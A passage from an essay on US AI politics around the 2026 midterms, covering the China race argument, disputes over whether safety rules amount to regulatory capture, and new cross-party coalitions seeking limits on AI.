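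Longtermists have no special reason to choose the lower number. If they expect a Chinese lead to end in a permanent worldwide dictatorship, they should count that outcome as an existential catastrophe and be more worried by the China argument than a nationalist who fears only a loss of American influence. They can still prefer an agreement that binds both countries, since it would reduce both dangers.

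Steve Bannon, by contrast, wants to cut China off from American AI technology so that the United States can slow down without losing to it. This would work only if export controls held China back for longer than the slowdown lasted, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they would.

### Whether safety rules protect the biggest companies

Sacks and Michael also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Michael told Fox News that the warnings about AI were "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that benefit "incumbents", meaning companies that already dominate the market. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Sacks was still warning of capture by the top AI companies the day after the midterms.

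Scott Alexander's reply has three parts. The first is that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which 72 per cent of the researchers surveyed, most of whom he says were academics, wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also mentions Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and now campaigns about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

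His second argument is that the executives were worried before they had companies to protect. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. Finally, Alexander thinks calling your own product deadly would be an incredibly stupid way to win customers or favourable rules.

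The first two arguments are convincing evidence that the fear is sincere. But sincere people can still cause regulatory capture by writing rules that suit their own company. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent and might have to close. Legislators can avoid most of this by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to build. Restrictions on models that anyone can download are harder to defend against the charge of regulatory capture, because those models compete directly with the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

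The incumbents' political spending is further evidence that they are not conspiring to get strict rules, since OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against such rules. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry from the left, complains that companies claimed in 2023 to be "pro-regulation" and later changed their message, which suggests that many of them came to see regulation as a burden. Anthropic may still expect to gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow, so legislators should check whether its proposals would give it that advantage.

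The proposals backed by Leading the Future also deserve scrutiny for self-interest. Its donors invest in or run AI companies, and a single, light set of national rules would save those companies money. An industry that persuades Congress to block state laws has influenced regulation in its own favour just as much as one that writes a licensing scheme.

### New alliances for limits

By the end of 2026, a politician's views on AI were a poor guide to their philosophy. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both want limits, but neither bases his case on how many people might live in the far future. They also disagree on policy, as Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants a national regulator and the technology embargo. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together object mainly to who controls AI.

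Some politicians now use the industry's own warnings against it. In his victory speech, Democratic senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers and warn that their AI could cause human extinction. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Republican Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

The industry's leaders are divided too, sometimes within one company. Altman has called for a slower pace, while Brockman helped pay for the campaign against strict rules. Musk agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down but spent more than $445 million on the midterms, much of it to help Republicans. Effective altruism has critics on every side, including a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

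These allies can agree on a law more easily than on a reason for it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Hashim expects a bill that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved to pass within months. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Compulsory testing would satisfy Public First and might satisfy Bannon, but Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which most company leaders who favour a slowdown would oppose.
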